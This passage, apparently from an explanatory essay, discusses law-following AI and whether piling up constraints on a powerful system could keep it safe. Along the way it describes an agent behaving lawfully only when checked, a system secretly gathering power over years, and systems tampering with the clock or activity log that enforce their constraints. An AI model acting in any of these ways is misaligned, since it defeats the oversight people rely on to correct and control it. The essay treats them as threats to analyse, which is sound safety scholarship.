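An agent that interprets the law might still favor a reading because it is convenient. O'Keefe and colleagues want it to interpret the law in good faith rather than rationalize. It could predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But some laws that bind governments rarely reach a court.

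Regulatory arbitrage is usually lawful, so an AI agent required to follow the law could still engage in it. An agent that followed every law to the letter could have designed a bank's conduit or Nvidia's A800. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that following the letter of the law invites the nearest unblocked strategy. Following its spirit requires moral and social judgment, which brings back the disputes about values that relying on law was meant to avoid.

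The second half of this objection is overstated. The judges in *Gregory v. Helvering* had to understand what Congress meant by a reorganization, but they didn't have to decide whether dividends ought to be taxed. Working out a law's purpose is a narrower task than deciding what is good, but it can still be difficult, as the dispute over the H20 chip showed.

Hernandez Delgado's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent may learn to behave lawfully only when someone is checking. She calls this "performative compliance" and recommends tests to reveal it, together with monitoring and limits on what agents can do after release.

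Some critics doubt that law adds anything. One objection, raised in a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's earlier forum essay, is that an AI system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe expects that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their discussions without claiming a consensus. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* leaves open the question of how to make AI obey both the letter and the spirit of the law.

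### Whether enough constraints would do

In arguments about AI constraints, one person often proposes a goal for a powerful AI system, another finds a loophole that leads to disaster, the first adds a constraint, and they continue until someone gives up. Some participants in online forums think people give up too early. If the first constraint lowers the chance of disaster from 99 to 90 percent and the next lowers it to 80, adding constraints looks more like ordinary debugging. A constraint only has to make a loophole harder to use than the honest method, not impossible.

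For example, the designers of a system that makes paperclips could ask it for at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any human death. The cap removes the reward for turning the planet into paperclips. The deadline rules out spending 20 years secretly gaining power. The condition against deaths discourages violence, because even a violent plan that usually succeeds would probably kill someone.

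Some of the evidence supports this argument. The sulfur cap worked without making cheating impossible, and in most of SocioHack's longer runs, no plan passed by the last round of patches. But constraints make a system less useful. A system that can plan only a minute ahead can't manage a long project, and developers who compete for customers may loosen its deadline. Supporters reply that even a generous deadline helps, and that the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep some constraints. They accept that a system might tamper with the clock that enforces its deadline.

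A new constraint adds less protection if the same trick can defeat both it and the existing ones. If ten constraints each stopped half of all harmful plans, independently of one another, about one plan in 1,000 would get past all ten. But if all ten rely on the same activity log, a system that learns to alter the log gets past all ten, and an eleventh constraint that relies on the log would not stop it either.
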